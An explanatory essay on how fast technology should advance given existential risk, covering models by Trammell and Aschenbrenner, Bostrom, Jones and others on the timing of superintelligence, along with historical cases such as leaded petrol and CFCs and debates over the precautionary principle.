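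This is a small gain, and it depends on a government that becomes extraordinarily cautious. With the simulation's parameters, the share of potential consumption that people keep eventually falls by 1.2 percent a year, so it halves about every 58 years. People still get richer, but by only 0.8 percent a year, because most of what new technology could give them goes towards safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that they are not arguing against regulating risky technology. They note that readers might take Andreessen's manifesto to oppose any large sacrifice for safety, and say that their paper does not support that view.

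Some evidence suggests that richer societies spend more on safety. Economist Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) cites research showing that health has taken a growing share of research spending, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules in rich countries has risen sharply since 1970. But most of this spending protects the people who pay for it. Preventing extinction benefits every country and every later generation, so each government is tempted to leave the cost to others.

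### The safest speed

Haste can also be dangerous in itself. A reader quoted in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early version of Aschenbrenner's paper, suspected that faster growth would shorten the dangerous period but raise the risk per year, leaving the total risk about the same. This is right if each new technology carries a fixed risk.

The 2024 paper models this with a hazard rate, or yearly risk, proportional to the speed of development raised to a power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ but halves the time development takes, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles it, as might happen if regulators could not keep up with so many experiments at once or companies skipped tests to stay ahead.

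If all the risk comes from transitions to new technologies, stopping technological progress is the safest choice, because people never run the later, perhaps more dangerous experiments. The economist Charles Jones compares economic growth that carries this risk to Russian roulette. In his model, people with ordinary preferences eventually put safety ahead of growth, and in some cases the economy stops growing entirely.

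With both kinds of risk, the safest speed lies somewhere between stopping and going as fast as possible. Let *s* be the speed of progress relative to today, and suppose that

*H* = 0.2/*s* + 0.1*s*

The first term is state risk, which falls as people get through dangerous conditions more quickly. The second is transition risk, which grows with haste when ζ is 2. The numbers are illustrative and don't estimate the real risks.

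| Speed *s* | State risk | Transition risk | Total hazard *H* | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 74% |
| 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 74% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 64% |

Going 40 percent faster than today is slightly safer, but going twice as fast is no safer than today's speed, and going four times as fast is as dangerous as going at half speed. If the two coefficients were swapped, the safest speed would be about 0.7 times today's, and the same reasoning would support slowing down. In general, the safest speed is the square root of the ratio of the state coefficient to the transition coefficient.

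Near the safest speed, changing the speed makes little difference, and making new technology safer to develop can matter more. Halving the transition coefficient to 0.05 at today's speed would raise the chance of survival from 74 to 78 percent, which no change of speed alone could achieve.

Web Smith, in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), told business readers that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 paper shows slowing technology usually makes catastrophe more likely. But he also quotes their explanation that faster growth increases transition risk if the yearly risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. In that case, they write, the safest growth rate can be finite, though it stays above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all". That rate could still be lower than today's.

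The answer therefore depends on which kind of risk is larger, and nobody has measured either. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and about 1 in 10 from AI. These are one philosopher's judgements, but if they are roughly right, most of the danger comes from technologies that people are still developing, and spending longer with existing ones adds comparatively little risk.

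A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, another online discussion, raised the related worry that the world may now be at the foot of a mountain of risk, where staying could be better than climbing. Suppose that the hazard rate today is 0.01 percent a year and that crossing the mountain adds 0.5 to the total hazard. A fifty-year pause adds 0.005. If crossing is just as dangerous afterwards, the pause has only added risk. But if people use those fifty years to reduce the hazard of crossing by more than 1 percent, the pause makes survival more likely.

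### When speeding up makes things worse

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard at a given level of technology depends on the date. The hazard rate equals the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, which falls over time as (1 + *t*)^−2 however fast technology advances. Its fall could represent the slow improvement of treaties and institutions. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the total hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Faster progress raises the risk in this example because it doesn't make safety improve any faster.

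In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, safety policy adjusts at once and is always optimal for the government's citizens. Real policy seems far from this. Ord estimated that the world was spending only about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures that also prevent smaller disasters. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little, even for governments that discount the future at ordinary rates. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that a policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the benefits of getting rich sooner. But if a technology advances within a few years, a ten-year delay in safety spending could last long enough to outweigh those benefits.

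The best policy response might also make faster progress less dangerous. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases costs a government almost the same whether it covers ten risky experiments or one, so making the experiments safe may cost less if they run at the same time than if they run one after another. For this reason, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speeding up can reduce the total risk even when ζ is above 1. They admit that their formula exaggerates the effect, because every laboratory needs its own supply of other precautions, such as protective equipment.

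The model has a single government, so it leaves out rivalry between states. An objection credited to Shulman in the early online discussion is that this rivalry could keep the risk high however rich people become. A rich government can afford more safety but also more weapons, and it may want weapons most when its rival is getting richer too. The United States and the Soviet Union built up their nuclear arsenals during decades when both became far wealthier. Each would have been safer if both had built fewer weapons, but neither could decide how many the other built.

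The argument for speed also depends on all technologies speeding up together. If only pathogen engineering speeds up, while vaccines and disease detection advance at their old pace, the world spends longer exposed to the danger without a defence. Extra investment in one field is much more common than a balanced speed-up across all of them, so the argument is little help in deciding whether to speed up AI in particular. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) describe scenarios for AI that could do all human work, ranging from human extinction to unprecedented growth and abundance. They consider the probabilities of these scenarios highly uncertain.

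### Will the danger pass?

Many people who think extinction is a serious risk also believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will give way to a much safer one if people survive it. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward* that the value of reducing the risk depends heavily on this belief. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century, forever. Humanity would then survive four more centuries on average, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would add only a twentieth of a century. If the risk were 1 percent in every century, the same cut would add a whole century. A higher risk therefore makes a cut of a given size less valuable, unless later centuries will be much safer.

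The case for faster progress also depends on the danger eventually passing. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, faster progress can't save humanity, but it can shorten the time that remains. With a constant hazard rate of 0.01 percent a year, humanity would last 10,000 years on average. If new technology permanently raised the rate to 0.1 percent, the average would fall to 1,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can reduce humanity's life expectancy in this way. Acceleration would then resemble Ord's case in which the end comes sooner, except that humanity could lose thousands of years for each year of progress it gained.

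According to a summary of his paper, Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve the best argument that the danger will pass, but he doesn't accept it. The 2020 model assumes that consumption causes the risk, so people can reduce it by consuming less. Thorstad thinks the most worrying risks come from the growth of technology. If people in a country bought fewer cars, they would emit less carbon dioxide, but they would still know how to engineer a virus.

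Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model escapes this criticism because the hazard rate now depends directly on technology. This change answers the objection as Thorstad stated it, but not his underlying doubt, because the new model still assumes that enough spending on safety can overcome whatever dangers technology creates. That is plausible for pandemics, where better ventilation, vaccines and monitoring would help. It is less clear for a weapon that one person could build and nobody could defend against, like the black ball in Bostrom's urn of inventions.

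### Clancy's estimate for science and engineered viruses

Clancy tried to weigh the benefits of science against one danger, viruses that terrorists or governments might engineer. He first estimated how much science benefits people by raising incomes and improving health. In his preferred model, the average dollar of science spending does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He then assumed that science would at some point enable many more people to make dangerous viruses, causing the yearly risk to jump, and that faster science would make this happen sooner.

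If there is no chance of civilisation ending, the benefits of science outweigh the new dangers unless those dangers kill more than about an extra 0.15 percent of the population each year. In a population of 8 billion, that is 12 million people.

For the size of the danger, Clancy relied on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people forecast long-run risks. About half were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in short-term forecasting, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as biosecurity. Participants made their own forecasts, debated them within their groups and then with the other side, and could revise them at each stage. These were their median forecasts of a pandemic that kills more than 1 percent of humanity within five years:

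| Cause of the pandemic | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineered pathogen | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogen | Specialists | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Other pathogen | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Other pathogen | Specialists | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

The specialists' forecast for engineered pathogens rises by about 0.34 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050. Even at that rate, the average pandemic of this kind would have to kill more than 40 percent of humanity to reach Clancy's break-even level. He found that the benefits of science still outweighed the harms when he varied his assumptions about population growth, the health effects of science and when the danger begins.

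After 2050, the specialists' forecast rises by only about 0.05 points a year, which suggests they expected the most dangerous period to pass. This is some evidence against Thorstad's doubt, but their forecast for other pathogens slows in a similar way. They may expect better defences against every kind of disease, or they may have been reluctant to give much higher numbers for distant dates.

The possibility that civilisation ends makes the result much less certain. Clancy estimates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. The specialists' forecasts of ordinary mortality are only about 20 times as high. In one version of the model, anyone who accepts the specialists' figures and values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want faster science. By proportion, the superforecasters' figures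 would raise that threshold to at least 14,000 years.

Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. But even 14,000 years is a low threshold for someone who hopes that humanity will last for millions of years, and the superforecasters' numbers might still be too high to justify speeding up progress. Participants also gave their forecasts in 2022, before chatbots could help people with laboratory work.

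The calculation leaves out the risks of AI itself, but Clancy considers how AI could change the answer. If AI were going to produce strong defences against engineered viruses by a certain date, speeding up academic biology could bring the weapons forward but not the defences. But if biology itself will eventually produce the defences, faster science could shorten the time people live without them.

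## What delay costs people who are alive now

If a technology would prevent deaths, some people will die because it is delayed. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) uses this figure to argue that slowing down advanced AI has victims too. A drug that prevented 1 percent of all deaths would save about 620,000 people a year. To justify holding it back for a year of extra testing, regulators would have to expect the testing to prevent a comparable loss. People can accept this arithmetic without accepting Andreessen's charge of murder, since regulators who ask for more tests are also trying to prevent deaths.

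The argument applies only to deaths that faster technological progress would prevent. Existing measures could prevent most child deaths, so it applies less to them than to ageing and age-related diseases such as dementia, which no existing treatment can stop.

### Bostrom's two calculations

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated an even larger loss from delay. People who settled the stars in our part of the universe could have so many descendants that, by his estimate, every second of delay forfeits trillions of potential lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed. If humanity's future could last a billion years, a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of about 10 million years (1 percent of a billion).

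This conclusion depends on counting future generations. Bostrom noted in 2003 that it would need some modification for anyone who counts only the interests of people who already exist, because those people may die before the benefits arrive. His 2026 paper works out what follows from this view, which is called person-affecting here. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people, but the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss.

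Almost everyone alive today will die within a century unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom hopes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will find treatments that reverse ageing. He therefore rejects the common comparison between building it and playing Russian roulette, since a player can be safe by putting down the gun. He compares it instead to a risky operation for severe heart disease, which a patient may reasonably choose because they are also in danger without it.

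### Now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If it succeeds, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, and stays there. Average remaining life is then 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

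(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be about 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would rise to 67 percent.

In Bostrom's model, launching at any risk below 97 percent is better than never launching, but that doesn't mean launching now is best, because people can usually wait. Suppose the risk today is 95 percent but safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. Launching now would then give an average of 70 more years of life in the model, while launching in about 15 years would give roughly 790.

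### How long to wait

Bostrom then asks when existing people should want the launch to happen. Each year of waiting makes it safer, but some people die before it comes. Let *p* be the current risk that a launch would kill everyone, and let *r* be the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. People's yearly chance of dying is *m*₀ (1/40, or 2.5 percent) before a successful launch and *m*₁ (1/1,400) afterwards. The best moment to launch comes when

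*r* × *p* = *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) − *m*₁

The left side is the safety gained by waiting a little longer. The right side is the chance of dying during the wait, counted only where the launch would have succeeded, minus a small credit for the ordinary life people enjoy in the meantime. If the risk starts at *p*₀, solving for the waiting time gives

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

with an immediate launch if the result is zero or less. This formula gives the following waits in years:

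| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress can favour an early launch. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, waiting a year makes the launch only half a percentage point safer, which doesn't make up for the people who die during that year. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, it drops from 50 percent to 5 percent after one year and to 0.5 percent after two, so further waiting soon adds little safety. The longest waits make sense between these extremes, when research steadily reduces the risk but takes many years to bring it to a low level.

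These waiting times are for people who accept a high risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk reaches about 19 percent. Starting from 50 percent, this takes 9.4 years, during which about a fifth of the people now alive would die. Waiting still raises average remaining life from 700 years to about 910, so even someone who cares only about existing people should reject an immediate launch in this case.

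So far, the model values a year of life in the year 3000 as much as a year of life now. If people discount the future by 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of only about 33 years, compared with 18 years for a life expectancy of 40. The limit in the now-or-never comparison then falls from 97 to about 44 percent, and the 9.4-year wait lengthens to 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, people have reason to want it sooner, and the wait shortens to 6.7 years. Beyond a certain point, further improvements in quality barely shorten the wait. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, the best wait would still be about 3.6 years, because people would still want the best chance of living to see it.

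Most people would also refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. This suggests they value the next ten years more than an extra ten years a millennium from now. Bostrom finds that allowing for this preference lengthens many of the waits, though not drastically.

### A pause near the end

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate, because researchers can learn some things only by studying the finished system, and they can use that system to help with the work. Bostrom therefore models a burst of progress once developers have a system they could launch, followed by diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly, sometimes faster than developers would by default, and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

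In a further version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, so developers test it repeatedly as they make it safer. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of setting a date in advance. This plan helps only if developers are willing to act on a failed test.

People's interests also differ. If a 50 percent risk falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about four months for someone who expects to live another 10 years, and nearly 15 years for a child who expects to live another 75. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour earlier launches, because the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose and less time to wait.

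He says that the analysis implies no particular policy. It covers only one moral perspective, and it assumes that someone controls the launch date, which no one does. A badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries, increase military control of AI or become permanent. He also leaves out considerations he thinks matter, such as the moral status of digital minds.

### When the benefit is higher income

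The acceptable risk is very different if AI makes people richer but doesn't help them live longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), this risk depends heavily on a parameter called γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If a person's consumption rises by 1 percent, the value of one more dollar to them falls by about γ percent. With γ at 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. With γ above 1, well-being can't rise past a certain ceiling, no matter how much people consume.

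Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. In his first model, running advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. Under these assumptions, people should keep running it until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, survival matters more to people as they get richer.

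With γ at 1, they reach this point after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have taken a 33 percent risk of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, having taken a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio is five, already below six, so they shouldn't start. Jones says the yearly risks are made up for illustration. The large difference between the results for 1 and 2 percent is a good reason not to treat any of them as a forecast.

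His second model has a single risk of extinction when people adopt the technology, which is closer to Bostrom's launch. Growiec and Prettner study a similar gamble, with faster growth but no effect on how long people live. They call the parameter θ (theta). These are the highest risks worth accepting:

| γ or θ | Jones: 10% growth | Jones: 10% growth and half the death rate | Growiec and Prettner: 30% growth |
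| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (1.01 for Jones) | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | – | – | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | – |

With γ at 2, Jones's figures imply that an average American already has six-sevenths of the greatest well-being that consumption could provide. Even infinite consumption would therefore justify a risk of only about 7 percent. The benefit of a longer life isn't limited in this way. If AI also halved the death rate, so that life expectancy rose from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent. With Bostrom's life expectancy of 1,400 years, it would be about 50 percent. Most of the gap between Bostrom's results and the cautious ones in the table therefore comes from different assumptions about how much AI would extend life.

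The smallest numbers in the table are hard to accept as estimates. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would have no value. With θ at 1.5, people would already have 99.5 percent of the greatest possible well-being, so AI could hardly make them better off. A year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's calibration. But in both models the acceptable risk falls steeply once θ is above 1, and Growiec and Prettner cite evidence that it is above 1 for most people.

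People who would accept a gamble can still have good reason to reduce its risk. Even with θ at 1, where Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 45 percent risk, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe. They also acknowledge a weakness in their formula, which uses one parameter for both people's attitude to risk and their willingness to move consumption between years, although these may differ.

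Jones also found that giving the future more weight doesn't always make people more cautious. When AI brings only wealth, caring more about later generations lowers the acceptable risk towards zero. But if AI also halves the death rate permanently, those generations live longer, and in one example the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent. This happens because the model compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. If people could get the same treatments later and more safely, waiting could preserve nearly all of that benefit.

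Jones acknowledges that waiting for safer AI might be better than either choice in his model. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended the model to include pauses. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, Houlden found that some pause was best for certain parameter values.

### Future generations

Suppose people in 1900 had faced Bostrom's now-or-never choice and judged it by the person-affecting view. They could have accepted a 97 percent risk of extinction for the sake of very long lives, even though almost everyone alive today would then probably never have existed. Many people think this shows that the view leaves out something important. Its defenders answer that someone who never exists isn't deprived of anything, and that we have a duty to help people but no similar duty to create happy ones. The view can still demand great sacrifices for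 strangers who are alive now, so it isn't selfish.

Giving future generations even a modest weight lengthens the wait considerably. In the case where the best wait is 9.4 years, people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations could wait nearly 20 years. The risk of extinction at launch would then fall from about 19 percent to about 6 percent.

Bostrom has told critics that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He regards it as one possible part of a more complex morality, and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies on its own, as he did for future generations in his earlier papers. He also points out that governments spend much more on present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. This is true, but someone can care less about future people than about present ones and still care whether any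 future people exist.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom says he thinks the paper's caveat that it takes only one perspective works as a "deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown the conclusion if anyone objected to its recklessness. He argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the one that counts future generations for later. The paper states the caveat clearly, but the comparison with surgery is much easier to remember and repeat.

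Existing people also care about others. Bostrom notes that some grandparents would accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while some younger people would want an earlier one for their parents. He expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. Haggstrom objects that this covers only concern for people alive today, whereas he and many others also care about generations not yet born. If an evaluation counted only existing people's interests but included everything they want, it would still have to include that concern.

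### Who gets the extra years

The models also depend on superintelligence giving nearly everyone a very long life. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can represent either the chance that everybody dies or the expected share of people who die. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Average remaining life would rise from 40 to 42 years, so the launch would be an improvement by this measure, but few people would accept an average as a justification for it.

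Similarly, Jones's model treats a certainty that a tenth of the population will die the same way as a 10 percent chance that everyone will, since an individual faces the same danger in both cases. He notes that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risks. Bostrom's calculation also gives failure a value of zero, as if death were the worst possible outcome. If a failed launch could leave people alive in lasting misery or servitude, the acceptable risk would be lower still.

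Ordinary medicine, perhaps with the help of narrower AI systems, might lengthen lives without superintelligence. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 200 years, fewer people would die during a delay. The best wait in the 9.4-year case would then be about 24 years, and the risk at launch would be about 4 percent. Bostrom agrees that a longer delay would be reasonable once effective treatments for ageing existed or were in sight. He has replied to critics that progress has been slow and that getting the treatments to most of the world would be difficult. His main results still assume that no such treatments arrive, so they may overstate the harm of waiting.

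### Consent

Surgeons need the patient's consent, but Bostrom doesn't discuss who would have to consent to launching superintelligence. Haggstrom considers this a shocking omission. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000.

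Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences may differ from their interests, for example because they misjudge how risky AI is or how good life could become. Haggstrom considers it paternalistic to override people's wishes for such reasons when doing so could kill everyone. Even if most people were mistaken, it wouldn't follow that a company's executives should decide for them.

A delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it. Someone with a fatal illness might accept a high risk for a chance of a cure, and a majority vote to wait would take that chance away. Such a patient can often choose a dangerous operation without endangering anyone else. But nobody could accept the risk of superintelligence only for themselves, because a failed launch would also kill the people who had voted to wait.

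## How fast to go when the harms are not yet known

Bostrom and Jones calculated how much risk people should accept from a technology, but a regulator can use their results only if someone knows roughly how large the risk is, and with a new technology usually nobody does. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify interfering. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

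In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that researchers cite the dilemma far more often than they discuss Collingridge's remedies. He wanted people to keep several options open and prefer technologies they could correct cheaply. For example, a country with many small power stations can abandon a bad design more easily than a country that depends on a few large ones.

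### Leaded petrol and CFCs

Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors (GM), helped to create two of the best-known examples. He announced in December 1921 that traces of lead stopped petrol from igniting too early in car engines, according to Sutton's history of leaded petrol in *Chemistry World*. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1922, before drivers could buy the new fuel, the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect on busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about the danger, Midgley wrote that GM had considered it seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken" (quoted in Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*).

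By 1925, at least eleven workers had died at plants making the lead additive for petrol. That year, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson correctly predicted that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed the slow poisoning. For decades, the industry and scientists it paid did nearly all the research. Independent scientists did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that people carried hundreds of times as much lead in their bodies as before the industrial revolution. Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* dates the end of American sales to 1986 and the European ban to 2000. Lead levels in children's blood fell quickly once countries phased the fuel out.

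Midgley and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 as a safer coolant for refrigerators, which then used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide that could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs didn't burn and were barely toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut CFC production under a treaty, the Montreal Protocol.

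| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | 1921 | 1928 |
| First sales | 1923 | Early 1930s |
| First warning | 1922 | 1974 |
| First major restrictions | 1970s | 1978 (American ban on most aerosol sprays) |
| End of most sales | 1986 in the United States, 2000 in Europe | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 elsewhere |

Leaded petrol fits only half of the dilemma. Control was slow, but people who understood lead had warned about it before it was first sold. They lacked proof that small doses in the street were harmful, and the companies that could most easily have paid for a proper study had little reason to want one.

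The harm from CFCs really was unknown at first, but governments controlled them faster than Collingridge's argument would suggest. They agreed on a treaty only thirteen years after the first warning, partly because few companies made CFCs and those companies could develop substitutes. The damage has lasted much longer than the production, since some CFCs stay in the air for about a century. Scientists advising the United Nations expect the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition in about 2066.

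### Who has to prove what

The precautionary principle comes in weak and strong forms. Governments adopted a weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This allows regulators to act early but doesn't oblige them to stop anything. The World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations adopted in 1982, contains a strong form, under which an activity shouldn't go ahead if people don't fully understand its potential harms. Other strong versions require whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe. Henderson took this position on leaded petrol. He thought nobody should introduce it widely without "absolute proof" that it posed no danger to the public.

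The weak form would have justified restricting leaded petrol in the 1920s, since regulators had credible warnings and, according to Needleman and Gee, an equally effective alternative in ethanol. Even the strong form might not have stopped CFCs, because their makers could have passed every safety test anyone in 1930 would have thought of. A rule that banned CFCs because they might do some harm nobody had imagined would also have banned every other new chemical, and households would have kept refrigerators that used poisonous coolants.

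Max More, the extropian philosopher, proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. Because he values people's freedom to innovate, he puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict it. He says they should rely on science instead of popular fears, count the benefits that would be lost, and keep the restriction in proportion to the probability and size of the harm.

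More's principle and the weak precautionary principle agree in many cases, because both allow a restriction when there is good evidence of harm and the restriction would do more good than harm. They disagree when the evidence is poor. In 1922 GM had no data showing that leaded petrol was safe, and its critics had no data from streets where people used it. Having to prove safety would have given GM a reason to pay for careful research, but because its critics had to prove harm, GM could profit from the lack of evidence. A proactionary regulator could partly fix this by requiring companies to fund independent studies while they sell the product, though More would presumably count that requirement as a restriction that needs its own justification.

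The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that people deciding about powerful technologies should give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones. He reasoned that technology takes enormous steps and leaves little time to correct mistakes, unlike evolution, whose small steps leave room for many mistakes. In his view, individuals may gamble with their own interests, but nobody may risk humanity's existence, however large the benefit might be. Jonas also thought it unfair to mock people whose warnings don't come true, since they gave the warnings to prevent the disaster. The ozone layer, for example, never thinned as much as scientists feared, largely because governments listened to them.

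The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market to avoid side effects leaves patients exposed to the disease it treats. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein thinks the principle seems workable only because people notice some dangers, especially vivid or unfamiliar ones, and overlook the rest.

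Sunstein's objection defeats strong precaution as a general rule, but it is weaker against Jonas, who was mainly concerned with threats to humanity as a whole. If only one option carries such a threat, his rule clearly favors the other. Sunstein himself supports special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that people also consider the downsides of those precautions. Jonas's rule gives no answer when both options might be catastrophic, as some people believe is the case with AI. Bostrom, for instance, thinks permanently halting technology would be an existential catastrophe too.

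### Adopting gradually

A regulator can let a technology spread slowly and watch what happens, rather than forbid it or leave it alone. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) work out how slowly it should spread. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology has a disastrous flaw. If a disaster occurs, some sectors can't switch back, so they continue to suffer the damage.

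Suppose that the chance of a flaw is 20 percent, and that a flaw, if it exists, takes 20 years on average to show itself. Each year without a disaster is then mild evidence that the technology is safe. The chance of a hidden flaw falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and about 3 percent after 40. A sector should switch when

*N* − *O* > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1) × *N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

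Here *N* and *O* are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, and *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are the rates at which the technologies improve. *ρ* is the discount rate, and *δ* is the damage a disaster would do, as a multiple of the new technology's output. The left side is what the sector gains now by switching. On the right, *μ* is the current chance of a flaw, *λ* is the yearly chance that an existing flaw becomes apparent, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is what the sector would lose if it couldn't switch back, which is all the output it could have had from the old technology plus the damage in excess of what the new one produces.

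In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 4 percent, half of the sectors that adopt would be unable to switch back, and damages range from one to five times output. They also assume that firms feel only part of the damage (its square root), so a sector that would do damage of 4 counts it as 2. Their formula then gives these dates, in years after the technology appears:

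| New technology improves by | First sectors should adopt | Last sectors should adopt | Last sectors do adopt if firms decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.6% a year | 18 | 43 | 31 |
| 3.8% a year | 9 | 59 | 40 |

Firms finish adopting the technology more than a decade too early in both cases. The faster-improving technology should take longer to spread everywhere, which Acemoglu and Lensman call surprising. It does more damage if it goes wrong, since they assume that harm grows with capability. Much of its value also lies in the distant future, so waiting a few more years gives up only a small part of it. The result reverses for sectors where the technology is worth more than the damage even a disaster would do.

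Firms may also adopt a new technology in the wrong order, starting with the most dangerous uses. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A uniform tax on the technology delays every sector without changing which adopts it first, so they suggest barring it from the most dangerous sectors for a fixed time and leaving the others free to use it.

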